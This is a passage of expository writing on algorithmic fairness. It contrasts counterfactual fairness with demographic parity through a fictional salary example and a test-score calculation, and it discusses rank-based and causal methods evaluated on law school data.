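When all effects of sex are removed from the fictional population, women earn 89 on average and men earn 88. Nobody's salary depends on their sex, so the result is counterfactually fair, but the groups still differ because the women are older. Counterfactual fairness therefore doesn't always produce demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of outputs in both groups.

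Rosenblatt and Witter prove that it does, but their proof assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. They average the fairness equation over everyone in each group. If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, the averages must be equal. This step fails in the example because salary depends on age, which isn't an effect of sex but is associated with it. Silva makes the same objection using causal graphs with such associations. Rosenblatt and Witter suggest using unequal rates as a simple test for unfairness, but that test would wrongly flag the salaries in this example as unfair.

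CFG can make the rates equal by removing the spurious effect as well. It adjusts women's ages to match men's, which lowers women's average salary to 88. Counterfactual fairness doesn't require this step.

The dispute also concerns the reverse claim, that equal rates are enough for counterfactual fairness. One of the simple algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend finds each person's rank within their own group and gives them the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. This makes the rates equal, but it is counterfactually fair only if people would have the same rank within their group had their sex been different.

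Silva's counterexample to the reverse claim breaks this assumption, and a version with test scores shows how much difference that can make. Suppose women's and men's test scores follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between a woman's actual score and the score she would have had as a man. If her actual score is 1, then her score as a man has

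mean = ρ and variance = 1 − ρ²

Her score as a man is certain to be 1 only if ρ = 1, which is the rank assumption. If ρ = 0.5, it would be 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The two groups have equal rates in both cases.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the methods on law school data. Their rank algorithm had a prediction error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 and 0.908 for two causal methods from Kusner and colleagues. The more accurate causal method clearly failed a test for equal rates because the background factors it had inferred differed between groups. Silva replies that this failure indicates a wrong causal model, not a flaw in the definition of counterfactual fairness.

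CFG relies on the same rank assumption when it adjusts individual records. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that no experiment can verify their counterfactual model, but they prove that some guarantees about groups, such as demographic parity, can hold even if the model is wrong. Such guarantees are enough for fictional applicants, because the analyst needs only the right distribution of profiles. Rosenblatt and Witter have a point in this case, because after full removal the analyst only needs to check that rates are equal among women and men of the same age. But if a company adjusted a real woman's record in the same way, equal rates wouldn't show that she got the salary she would have had as a man.

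If the analyst permits some paths, some difference between the groups' rates is intended. With only education permitted and the spurious effect removed, women in the fictional population earn 85 and men earn 88. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, describe business necessity as a range between two standards. The standard is equal rates if the analyst permits no paths, and predictive parity if the analyst permits all of them. Predictive parity requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for women and men.
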